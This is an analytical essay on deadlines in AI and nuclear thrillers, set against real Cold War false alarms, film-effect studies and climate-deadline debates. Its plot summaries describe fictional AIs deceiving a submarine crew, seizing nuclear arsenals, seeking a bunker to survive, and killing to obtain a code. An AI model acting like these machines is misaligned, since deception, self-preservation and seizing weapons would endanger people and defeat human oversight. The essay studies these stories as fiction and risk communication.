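D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) differs in including a warning before activation, while people can still act on it. Forbin tells the President he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President brushes them aside. In the novel the leaders also give in before either missile lands, and the computers destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands. When Colossus later discovers the sabotage, it detonates the tampered warhead and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

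At the end of both the novel and the film, Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" The novel then ends on a less certain "Never?" Jones wrote two sequels, which involve Martians, according to Reactor. The first is titled *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), so the point of no return in the original novel can apparently be undone.

### The ending and the box office

Dave Kehr's *Chicago Reader* review, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, calls *Colossus* "above-average science fiction" but complains that its script, though literate, lacks an effective ending. Reactor defends the ending as abrupt and grim but fitting, and says the film has the structure of a thriller and the ending of a horror film. That combination may explain Kehr's complaint. The missile exchange and the secret plan lead viewers to expect a last attempt that either works or fails, but the film stops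 after one line of defiance. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film says that the computers are in charge at the end and likely to stay that way.

*Colossus* cost about $2 million, and the cinemas that *Variety* tracked in 1970 took in $308,828. *WarGames* cost $12 million and earned almost $80 million in the United States and Canada, and about $125 million worldwide. These figures alone don't show that audiences prefer a story that ends in rescue to one that ends in defeat.

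One pair of films cannot show that. Even if endings made no difference to ticket sales, the film with the rescue would earn more in about half of such pairs. These two films also differ in many other ways. The producer of *Colossus* wanted a relatively unknown lead, and the studio changed the title. The film first opened in a single New York cinema without publicity, where it made $7,473 in a week. *WarGames* came out thirteen years later, when home computers and arcade games were popular, and the idea of a teenager starting a war by telephone was new enough to worry President Reagan.

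Trailers From Hell's *Colossus* reports that Universal began the film in 1968 and then held up its release. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) attributes the delay to the film's grimness. If that is right, the ending may have hurt the film's earnings regardless of public taste, because executives who expected people to dislike it gave them few chances to see it. Finding out what audiences prefer would require comparing many films with similar budgets and releases.

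### Where the clocks came from

In both films the AI is dangerous because it has nuclear missiles. Once a ballistic missile has left its silo, physics largely determines when it will land, so a government that detects the launch knows how long it has, and so does the audience. The missile's flight time gives screenwriters a realistic reason for the characters to have half an hour.

Actual warning times were short. According to the National Security Archive, the radars the United States had by the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Satellites later raised this to 25 or 30 minutes by detecting the heat of launches. A separate radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the American coast.

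Nuclear thrillers used such deadlines before computers became the villains. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek compares the missile exchange in *Colossus* to *Fail-Safe* (1964), in which an accident sends an American nuclear attack towards the Soviet Union. In *WarGames*, the 28 hours and the launch code set deadlines that have nothing to do with missile flight times. But Cold War audiences already believed that the world could end within half an hour of an alarm, and a film about a military computer could rely on that belief.

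Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that a false alarm at NORAD inspired *WarGames*. That claim deserves some caution, because the foundation gets the year of the film wrong and the script, which the writers began in 1979, was originally about a dying scientist and a gifted boy, with no computers or hacking. However, the writers later visited NORAD and based Beringer on its commander, so they could easily have heard about the alarm.

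On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display and on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who put a training tape into the computer by mistake. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion. In its account, test software somehow got into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

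*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is the official account given to President Jimmy Carter. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected nothing. The warning satellites showed no launches either. Officers noticed these contradictions within a minute. They held an emergency conference, and in less than six minutes they had concluded that the attack was not real. They never called the higher-level conference that would have included the President. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the President would have directed a nuclear war took off without him.

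The Air Force Historical Foundation puts the time until NORAD was confident at eight minutes rather than six. The difference would matter little for missiles from the Soviet Union, since six minutes is about a quarter of a 25-minute warning and eight is about a third. But the display showed submarine-launched missiles. With seven minutes' warning, a six-minute assessment would leave one minute to decide on a response, and an eight-minute assessment would end after the first explosions. With three minutes' warning, both would be far too slow. It helped most that the contradictions were obvious within the first minute.

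Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that the episode was reassuring on the whole, and praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". McKittrick removes this human override in the first minutes of *WarGames*. But Brown was defending his own department, and Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Odom and colleagues told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their readiness.

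The best-known story about these alarms comes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He recalled that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. By his account, he was a minute away from phoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip set off another alarm. Notes that Odom made at the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened at all. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory, and people tend to repeat a story this dramatic without checking it.

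The other famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, a few months after *WarGames* opened, so the film cannot have borrowed from it. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and that relations with Washington were very bad.

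Petrov had roughly 15 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. He could pass the warning to his superiors, who would decide whether to strike back, or declare it a false alarm. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass it on, but he declared it false. He reasoned mainly that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the new satellites, and a few minutes later, when the missiles should have come into view, the more reliable ground radar showed nothing.

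He could not be certain until the time of impact had passed, about 23 minutes after the warning. If he really had 15 minutes, he had to decide well before then. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning, and they might have doubted it too, so it is hard to tell how close the world came to war that night.

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, officers faced a real time limit, but they could have caused a disaster by acting before it ran out. They compared the alarm with other evidence and held back. The simulated attack in *WarGames* is the closest parallel among the two films' countdowns, because Beringer saves the world by waiting. In the film's finale, waiting would be fatal, and the officers have to stop the machine before it finishes working out the launch code.

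The officers at NORAD and Petrov also knew what they were looking for. Missiles follow a flight path, and several kinds of sensor can confirm or contradict a report of an attack. A computer program preparing to do harm has no such path to track, and unless it controls missiles, the screenwriter needs another source for the deadline.

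## Deadlines in recent AI thrillers

Deadlines in recent AI thrillers have come from a court's rules, from soldiers that fall apart after 29 minutes and from a time traveller's knowledge of the future. The most expensive of these films, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), returned to missiles for its deadline.

Five AI films that opened in American cinemas between 2023 and 2026, and one nuclear thriller without a rogue AI (*A House of Dynamite*), handle the clock like this:

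| Film | Who notices the danger | What sets the deadline | How long | Decisive action | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) | Spies and governments | The sale of a key | One day | Get the key | Yes, but the AI is still free |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The US President and Ethan Hunt's team | The AI's takeover of nuclear arsenals | Three days | Trap the AI on a drive | Yes |
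| *Tron: Ares* (2025) | The head of a rival company | The lifespan of AI soldiers | 29 minutes | Shut down a mainframe | Yes |
| *Mercy* (2026) | The accused man | A court's timer | 90 minutes | Prove his innocence | Yes |
| *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) | A time traveller | The creation of the AI | Until his countdown reaches zero | Install a safety protocol | No |
| *A House of Dynamite* (2025) | US officials | A missile's flight time | 18 minutes | Shoot it down | No |

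Six films picked for being thrillers cannot show how common deadlines are, but they do show where writers get them.

### The same AI with and without missiles

In the two *Mission: Impossible* films, Ethan Hunt fights an AI called the Entity. It begins as a cyber weapon for sabotaging a Russian submarine, tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, and disappears into the world's computer networks. Early in *Dead Reckoning*, the CIA director explains that it can control defence intelligence and financial networks around the world. So the people in charge recognise the danger in good time, but the great powers all want to own the Entity and race each other for a key to the chamber in the wreck that holds its source code.

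The deadlines in *Dead Reckoning* come from people, and nobody knows when the Entity will do something irreversible. An arms dealer plans to sell the key on the Orient Express the next day. At the climax, the train is running out of control towards a bridge that the Entity's agent, Gabriel, has blown up. Hunt saves the passengers and gets the key, but the Entity is still free when the film ends.

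*The Final Reckoning* picks up the story two months later. The Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals with help from undercover members of a doomsday cult. When the Americans catch Hunt, the Entity is three days away from seizing the remaining arsenals and starting a nuclear war. Hunt and the CIA already knew that the Entity was dangerous, but the film has a deadline for the end of the world because the Entity now wants missiles.

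The shrinking number of safe arsenals also lets the audience follow the Entity's progress, much as the letters of the launch code do in *WarGames*. A government that knows it is next has good reason to disconnect its missiles, so the Entity would do better to hide its successes until it controlled every arsenal. But then the characters would not learn of the danger until the missiles launched.

### From three days to a tenth of a second

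The Entity demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa so that it can survive the war it is about to start. Hunt plans to trick it into entering a removable drive instead of the bunker's mainframe. He first needs the position of the sunken submarine, which a former CIA analyst on a remote island has memorised. He must then dive to the wreck, recover the Podkova, a module containing the Entity's code, and connect it to the Poison Pill, malware that his colleague Luther wrote and Gabriel has stolen.

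Hunt takes the Poison Pill from Gabriel after a chase in two biplanes, and joins the two devices while parachuting to the ground. In the bunker, a former thief named Grace has 100 milliseconds to pull out the drive containing the Entity, according to ComingSoon's *Mission: Impossible 8 Ending*.

Grace's window of about a tenth of a second is too short for a human to react. People usually need at least a fifth of a second to respond to a light, and athletics officials call a false start if a sprinter starts within 100 milliseconds of the gun. Grace therefore has to start pulling before the Entity arrives and guess the timing. If she knew only which second to expect it in, and pulled at a random moment during that second, she would succeed about one time in ten.

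Three days contain about 2.6 million 100-millisecond windows, so the film shortens its deadline by a far larger factor than *WarGames*, which goes from 28 hours to six minutes. Hunt's team has to find the wreck, recover the module, get back the malware, lure the Entity into the drive and pull the drive out, but the short final window makes the decisive action look like a single step. If each step had an 80% chance of working, the whole plan would work about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

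Meanwhile, other members of the team defuse a nuclear bomb and operate on a wounded colleague. They win "at the very last second", according to /Film's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained*. By then the Entity has taken control of the last arsenals, so they have missed the original deadline, but they still have time because the launch comes slightly later.

President Sloane's advisers want her to destroy the captured arsenals with an all-out nuclear attack, and she refuses. Popverse finds this part of the plot almost unnecessary, but her choice is much harder than the film makes it look. Suppose that her attack would kill *S* people and prevent the Entity's launch with probability *q*, that a launch would kill *L* people, and that Hunt will succeed with probability *p* if she holds back. Counting only deaths, she should refuse if

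(1 − p) × L < S + (1 − q) × L,

which simplifies to

p > q − S / L.

If her attack would kill 100 million people and the Entity's launch would kill 5 billion, S / L is 0.02. If her attack were certain to prevent the launch, she should refuse only if Hunt had more than a 98% chance of success. If it had an even chance of working, he would still need more than 48%. A man falling out of the sky with a stolen device probably doesn't have a 48% chance, but refusing looks obviously right to an audience that expects Tom Cruise's character to succeed.

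Some work remains after the rescue. ComingSoon mentions a brief worldwide blackout, which would itself be a disaster for many hospitals. The Entity still exists, and GamesRadar+'s *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained* concludes that Hunt now has to keep it safe. The article also assumes that the Entity's misinformation stops spreading, though the film never shows this.

A more basic problem with the trap is that software normally travels by copying itself. If the Entity had left one copy anywhere else, Grace would have caught only a duplicate. In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, Boyd complains that AI films offer the comforting fantasy that "the system can still be located", whereas real systems are often spread across many machines and backed up. He names *Terminator 3* (2003) as an exception, because its military AI is already too widely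 distributed for the heroes to stop the nuclear war.

### A lifespan, a court and a time traveller

Unlike most ticking-clock plots, *Tron: Ares* sets its deadline for the machines rather than the hero. Two companies can turn digital objects into real ones, but nothing they make lasts longer than 29 minutes. The chief executive of one company, Dillinger Systems, sends two manufactured soldiers, Ares and Athena, to take a "permanence code" from Eve Kim, the head of the rival company. Kim can stay out of their reach until they fall apart, but Dillinger can always make them again. If Dillinger got the code, she would lose even that temporary respite, so she needs to preserve the time limit.

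Elisabeth, the mother of Dillinger's chief executive, takes the company back from him and tries to switch off the lasers that make the soldiers. Athena, under orders to get the code "by any means", treats her as an obstacle and kills her. Kim's colleagues are not near Athena, so they are able to break into the company's system from outside and shut down its mainframe, which stops the soldiers from returning.

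In *Mercy*, the people of Los Angeles set the deadline. The film is set in 2029, when a special court gives anyone accused of a violent crime 90 minutes in a chair to convince an AI judge of their innocence. If they fail, the chair kills them. Chris Raven, a detective who has championed the court, wakes up in the chair accused of murdering his wife. The law forbids an AI to take a human life, so the judge, Maddox, does not control the timer and can only release him before it runs out. The filmmakers may have chosen the 90-minute limit to fit the film's 100-minute running time.

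The court in *Mercy* also gives Raven a 97.5% probability of guilt, which he must bring down to 92% to be released. The odds of guilt must fall from 39 to 1 to 11.5 to 1, so he needs evidence about 3.4 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. A moderately convincing alibi would be enough. If the court's figures are accurate, 8 out of every 100 defendants who score exactly 92% are innocent.

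Raven clears himself with time to spare but stays in the chair, because while the trial continues he can use the judge's access to every camera and phone in the city to stop a man with a truck full of explosives. The man's brother, David Webb, was the first person the court executed. Raven's police partner had removed a phone that supported Webb's alibi because she wanted the court's first verdict to be a success. Webb presumably had his 90 minutes too, but they were no use to him without the phone, and no one discovered the mistake until after his execution.

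*Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, a comedy, comes closest to the idea that people have to act before a crisis begins. A man arrives in a Los Angeles diner from a future that AI has destroyed. He says nobody can prevent the AI from being created, but somebody can still install a safety protocol before it becomes sentient. A nine-year-old boy is building the AI nearby. The man carries a countdown to its creation, so he and his recruits know exactly how long they have.

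The diners know the date only because the man comes from the future. They have seen teenagers hypnotised by their phones and an AI imitation of a dead child, but they did not learn the date from either. The man also needs the time machine because he keeps failing, and this is his 117th attempt. His recruits install the protocol and are celebrating when he realises that something is wrong and leaves to begin attempt 118. A plan with a one in 40 chance of working would fail 117 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so his chance on each attempt has probably been lower than that, unless he is getting better with practice. People without a time machine would get only one attempt, and they might well not notice that it had failed.

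The deadlines did not make these films hits. *Mercy* earned about $55 million on a budget of $60 million, *Good Luck* earned about $10 million on a budget of $20 million, and *Tron: Ares* lost more than $130 million by analysts' estimates. Even the two *Mission: Impossible* films, which earned nearly $600 million each, were disappointing given their budgets. Because all five films have deadlines, it is impossible to tell from their earnings whether films without one would have done better.

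### Films without a countdown

*Her* (2013) and *Ex Machina* (2015) are among the best-known AI films of their decade, and neither has a public countdown. In *Ex Machina*, a robot named Ava escapes her inventor's house by winning over one lonely man. As Boyd points out, she doesn't need an army. The man realises he has misjudged her only once she is free, and no authority outside the house is working to a deadline because none knows there is anything to prevent.

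In *Her*, Theodore falls in love with Samantha, the AI in his operating system, and she gradually outgrows him. In the end, all the AIs leave. He could not have stopped this at any point, and it isn't clear that anyone should have tried. Boyd classes the film as one with no doom but calls the ending "a kind of existential demotion".

An AI film can also leave out the rogue machine. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* portrays Sam Altman and the rise of OpenAI. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found the film despairing but exhilarating. It premiered at the New York Film Festival, and ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives its cinema release date as December.

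### A clock with no rescue

*A House of Dynamite*, directed by Kathryn Bigelow, has the most conventional deadline. A single nuclear missile is 18 minutes from Chicago. The film shows those minutes three times, first with the White House Situation Room, then with the military command in charge of nuclear weapons, and finally with the President.

The alarm in *A House of Dynamite* is real, and after some initial doubt everyone believes it. The crew of an Alaskan base fires two interceptors. DiLillo (2025), in *Unlock the Ending of A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE*, puts their success rate in tests at barely above 50%. If each has an even chance of hitting and they fail independently, both will miss a quarter of the time, and a shared design flaw would make that more likely. One interceptor fails to separate properly and the other misses. After that nobody can save Chicago, though the missile is still minutes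 away. One of the soldiers in Alaska realizes this, stumbles outside and is sick. The film leaves more time between the point of no return and the harm than most countdown films do.

The officials still have to decide whether to strike back, and against whom. They know where the missile will land and when, but not who launched it. The Russians deny responsibility, and the deputy national security adviser believes them but cannot prove it. A general presses for an immediate response. The screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, estimates that a president would have only three or four minutes of the 18 to decide, probably while aides were rushing him to safety. The film's president is at a basketball event with schoolchildren when the news arrives.

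DiLillo writes that the missile reaches Chicago, but the film shows no explosion and ends before the audience learns what the President has chosen. Bigelow told Netflix that she wanted people to leave asking "OK, what do we do now?" By repeating the same 18 minutes, she also gives up most of the suspense about the interceptors, because the audience knows after the first chapter that they missed. Only the President's decision remains uncertain.

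Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite get wrong* mistakenly groups Bigelow's film with stories of humans against machines. It more usefully quotes Josh Keating, who covers international conflict for Vox. He considers an AI seizing nuclear weapons a theoretical concern for now, and worries more that officials will rely on AI in nuclear command systems without understanding how it works. The film's President could face that problem even if no AI went rogue. If a program identified Russia as the most likely culprit, he would have about three minutes to decide whether to believe it.

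### How AI films end

On his website, Fictionphile, Boyd also classifies 157 AI films from about a century of cinema by how they end. In 81 the characters avert the threat, in 56 the AI never threatens humanity as a whole, and in 20 it wins for good, which he calls "full doom". The characters therefore avert the threat in about 80% of the 101 films in which the AI threatens humanity.

This classification comes from one site and has some inconsistencies. Elsewhere in the article, Boyd gives the number of films as 61 and the share of full doom as roughly one in nine, whereas 20 out of 157 is closer to one in eight. He also defines a category for threats that are still active when the film ends, but his totals have no films in it, though *Dead Reckoning* is an obvious candidate. Reclassifying a few such films could noticeably change the number of full-doom endings, since there are only 20.

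The 80% figure also measures how often the humans win, not how often they know how much time they have. A threat counts as averted whether the heroes race a nuclear countdown or destroy a murderous doll that never set one. Some full-doom films also have deadlines. Boyd puts *Colossus* in that group, though its characters stop one of two missiles in time and think they have three years to disarm the machine. Counting the deadlines would mean going through the films and noting each one, as Bordwell and his colleagues did with their hundred Hollywood films.

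## Whether films shape what people expect

Counting the deadlines in AI films would show what audiences see, but not whether they then expect a real crisis to leave time to act. Some of the best evidence on that question concerns films about hacking and the climate.

### Learning from things that never happened

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) suggests that people treat a film more like an episode from another planet's history, which may not repeat itself here but still seems to count as evidence. He doesn't claim that they believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake himself.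 When somebody cited an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

Yudkowsky's argument goes further than Bostrom's point about which stories are fun to watch. Even a writer who doesn't care about suspense has to settle on one course of events. A forecaster can put a 20% chance on a crisis that lasts a day and a 10% chance on one that lasts a year, but a screenwriter has to choose one length, which for the Entity is three days. Yudkowsky overstates this a little, since a director like Antonioni can leave the date out.

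He also thinks much of the harm from films occurs before anyone weighs any evidence, because films influence which possibility people discuss. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. If *The Matrix* is a "100-bit proposition", its odds start at about 1 in 10³⁰. Raising them to 1 in 4 takes 98 bits of evidence, and only five more bits make them 8 to 1 in favour. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits of evidence.

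That works well against robot armies and human batteries, but less well against the assumption that humans will have time to intervene, because people could easily think of the yes-or-no question "will there be time to act?" without a film. The bigger problem is that viewers may never ask it, because films leave the assumption unspoken.

Yudkowsky draws on conversations rather than measurements. He also relies partly on psychological research in which glimpsing a single word changed people's judgements, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known experiments of that kind. He plausibly explains how a film could mislead someone, but he doesn't show how often this happens.

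### Two presidents at Camp David

Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had met the Reagans at his parents' dinner parties and arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, as he recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*.

The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan described the plot of *WarGames* and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of computers and telecommunications. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan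 (2016) pieces this story together from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library, and considers the film a direct influence on policy.

The paperwork fits his account but doesn't prove it. According to a CIA routing slip dated 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications directive. The group first met on 29 August, nearly 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had already prepared a draft. Neither the slip nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The slip does note that adding computers greatly changed the old directive's scope, and Reagan had asked about computers. But the NSA could have wanted that change anyway, and the White House's final text,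 *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with recent advances in microelectronics.

Experts had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. When the *WarGames* writers asked him whether a teenager could plausibly reach NORAD's computer by phone, he told them that officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, who supplied Vessey's answer, was a former NSA analyst and knew that the agency had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems. These people learned little from the film, but it got their warning to the President and so may have led to earlier recognition of the problem, though nobody can say how much earlier.

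Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees in Congress also watched clips from *WarGames* while preparing the first federal laws against hacking. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films changed the President's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which Reagan had formed long before. That is compatible with Kaplan's claim, which is about computer security. Reagan asked whether somebody could break in, but the answer he got doesn't show whether he expected a 28-hour warning if they did.

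The evidence about Joe Biden is weaker. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. This is a single, half-joking sentence from one aide, who took for granted that Biden was already worried.

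Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, after months of meetings. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Boak and O'Brien link these fakes to the part of the order on labelling AI-generated content, but they don't link the film to any part of it. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was in charge of the administration's AI strategy by the spring. *Dead Reckoning* didn't open until July, so it can't have started the work, and at most it made the President more impatient to finish.

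Even so, both cases suggest that thrillers don't only breed complacency. Two presidents watched a film in which the heroes have time to act, and their governments then acted before any comparable crisis. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, told MEL Magazine that many of them want to frighten the public into supporting a cause. He calls this the "WarGames Effect" and compares it to the Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge a terrible fate that he can still prevent. If Kirby is right, such films are useful partly because they assume there is time to act, since people have much less reason to change if they are told it is too late.

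But journalists wrote about these two cases because a policy followed. The Reagans showed films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, and there is no oral history of the weekends after which Reagan took no action. Congress later passed a law overriding NSDD-145 because it gave the NSA authority over private computers, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### What audiences said afterwards

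Researchers have studied ordinary viewers more closely for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) reports a nationally representative survey of Americans a week before the release and another four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film, to compare them with people who hadn't.

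Leiserowitz reports in a later essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*, that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Over 80% of viewers expected more intense weather in the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age. He also reports that the film's effect on beliefs, worry and support for climate policy remained after he controlled for demographic and political differences.

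The essay gives percentages but not group sizes, so readers can't calculate the margin of error on the 11-point gap. With 100 viewers and 500 non-viewers, for example, it would be about eight points either way. Leiserowitz estimates that 10% of the US population saw the film, so even if it caused the entire gap, it would have raised national concern by about one percentage point.

People also choose which films to see. Big Think points out that *The Passion of the Christ* mostly drew people who were already religious, and strengthened their existing beliefs. Controlling for age or party can't fully remove such differences between viewers and non-viewers, because two Democrats of the same age may still differ in how much they worry about the climate.

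Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge got round this problem by surveying some cinema-goers before the film and others after it. Both groups had chosen to go, so they should have been fairly similar beforehand. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), people who had just seen the film were more willing to spend money on reducing greenhouse gases but understood the science less well. They were spending an imaginary $1,000, so they may have been more generous than they would be with real money. A research review by Connect4Climate (2024) describes the findings on climate films as mixed overall, though the films generally raise concern.

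None of these results shows whether viewers expect a warning or time to act. Leiserowitz came closest. In his research proposal, listed on Grantome, he predicted that *The Day After Tomorrow* would make people think of climate change as abrupt rather than gradual, and he later reported that it had changed their picture of how the climate works. But someone who expects abrupt change could think either that there will be a clear moment to act or that there will be no time at all. The film is also an odd test of the assumption, since its hero can rescue his son but can't stop the ice age.

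More concern doesn't settle the matter, because a film could raise people's concern and their confidence in a last-minute rescue together. Let *p* be the chance a viewer gives to a disaster, *w* the chance that a warning would leave time to stop it, *D* the damage and *C* the cost of preventing it now. If stopping it later costs nothing extra, somebody who waits for the warning should expect to lose p × (1 − w) × D. Acting now is worth it if

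C < p × (1 − w) × D.

Suppose a film raises *p* from 10% to 12% and *w* from 40% to 50%. Then p × (1 − w) is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 before the film and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 after it. The film would look successful in a survey of concern, but the viewer should be willing to pay the same amount for prevention as before. If *w* had risen to 60%, the viewer should be willing to pay less, despite being more worried.

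The objection to ticking-clock films depends on that second number, which the studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* didn't measure. They therefore don't test the claim that AI thrillers lead people to expect a window for intervention, though it may still be true. A direct test would randomly assign people to watch one of two cuts of the same AI film, one with a countdown and one in which the characters learn of the danger too late. Researchers would then ask viewers how likely a real crisis would be to leave time to act. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who expect enough time, they would need about 390 people in each group. To detect a rise of only three points, they would need more than 4,000 in each. They should probably also ask again a few months later, when most viewers have forgotten the film.

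### Deadlines for real dangers

Campaigners use countdowns too, most often about climate change. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated that at the current rate the world would probably reach 1.5 °C of warming between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Newspapers took the lower figure and reported that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

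*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this number came about. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, then expressed the danger as a temperature. Scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit, and then converted the budget into years. Two research institutions put countdown clocks on their websites.

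The carbon clock differs from the one on a film bomb because its speed depends on what people do. A budget of 400 units lasts ten years at 40 units a year, but twenty years at 20. Officials can also gain time without cutting emissions, either by redefining the deadline so that temperatures may exceed the limit for a while and come back down, or by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Asayama and colleagues compare reflecting sunlight to borrowing, since somebody must later remove the carbon or keep up the cooling indefinitely.

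They also expect other harms. A declared emergency could become an excuse for authoritarian government. Policies that merely meet the number could crowd out fairer or more lasting ones, and people who weren't already worried may find the message alarmist. Above all, if the date passes without the disaster people expected, they may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. Climate damage is more likely to be gradual or intermittent than to begin all at once.

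Most of this is prediction. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research on how scarcity makes people borrow too much, but they don't measure trust in scientists before and after a missed deadline. One of them, Mike Hulme, has told Grist that the 1.5 °C goal was practically impossible from the start, so he has a reason to dislike this deadline in particular.

At least one prominent climate deadline has already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a 2017 *Nature* essay in which seven leading figures in climate policy warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. Emissions fell during the pandemic and then rose to new records. No visible event marked the deadline, but that doesn't show the essay was wrong, because it was about what would still be possible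 afterwards. A point of no return that has passed can look just like a false alarm. People may also suspect that AI forecasts are false alarms, and the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* has already revised its dates.

The Doomsday Clock avoids this problem because its setting represents a level of danger rather than an amount of time. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published it since 1947, and its experts move the hands closer to midnight when they think the world has become more dangerous. They can also move them back, as they did in 1991, from ten minutes before midnight to seventeen. Since 2020 they have kept the setting at 100 seconds or less, for reasons that include nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies such as AI. The setting isn't proved wrong when 100 seconds pass without a catastrophe, but people can't use it to plan how long they have to act. After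 years so close to midnight, the experts also have little room left to show that the danger has grown.

Deadlines have advantages. Asayama and colleagues accept that years mean more to most people than degrees or tonnes of carbon, and that the 2030 date may have helped to create the youth climate movement. They also cite research on scarcity suggesting that people concentrate better when time is short. Biden's order also set deadlines, giving agencies 90 to 365 days for their tasks, with the earliest dates for safety and security. These were due dates for officials' work rather than predictions of when AI would become dangerous, so a missed one would have meant only that the work was late, not that the world was doomed or the experts had been wrong.

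People can also convey urgency without naming a deadline. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 years, and the response takes five years. If people start today, they have a 75% chance of finishing in time. Each year of delay lowers that chance by five percentage points, so after ten years it is down to 25%. No single year is the one in which they must begin. A campaigner who wrote "15 years left" on a banner would be giving the date when the chance of success reaches zero.

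## Whether there will be a clear alarm

In most thrillers, somebody eventually convinces the people in charge. In *WarGames*, this takes David most of 28 hours and the help of the machine's designer. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no such moment will come for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He thought there might be little sign of AGI in advance, and that people would be able to dispute any signs that did appear until it was running, so anyone waiting for a clear alarm would wait too long.

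### Smoke in the waiting room

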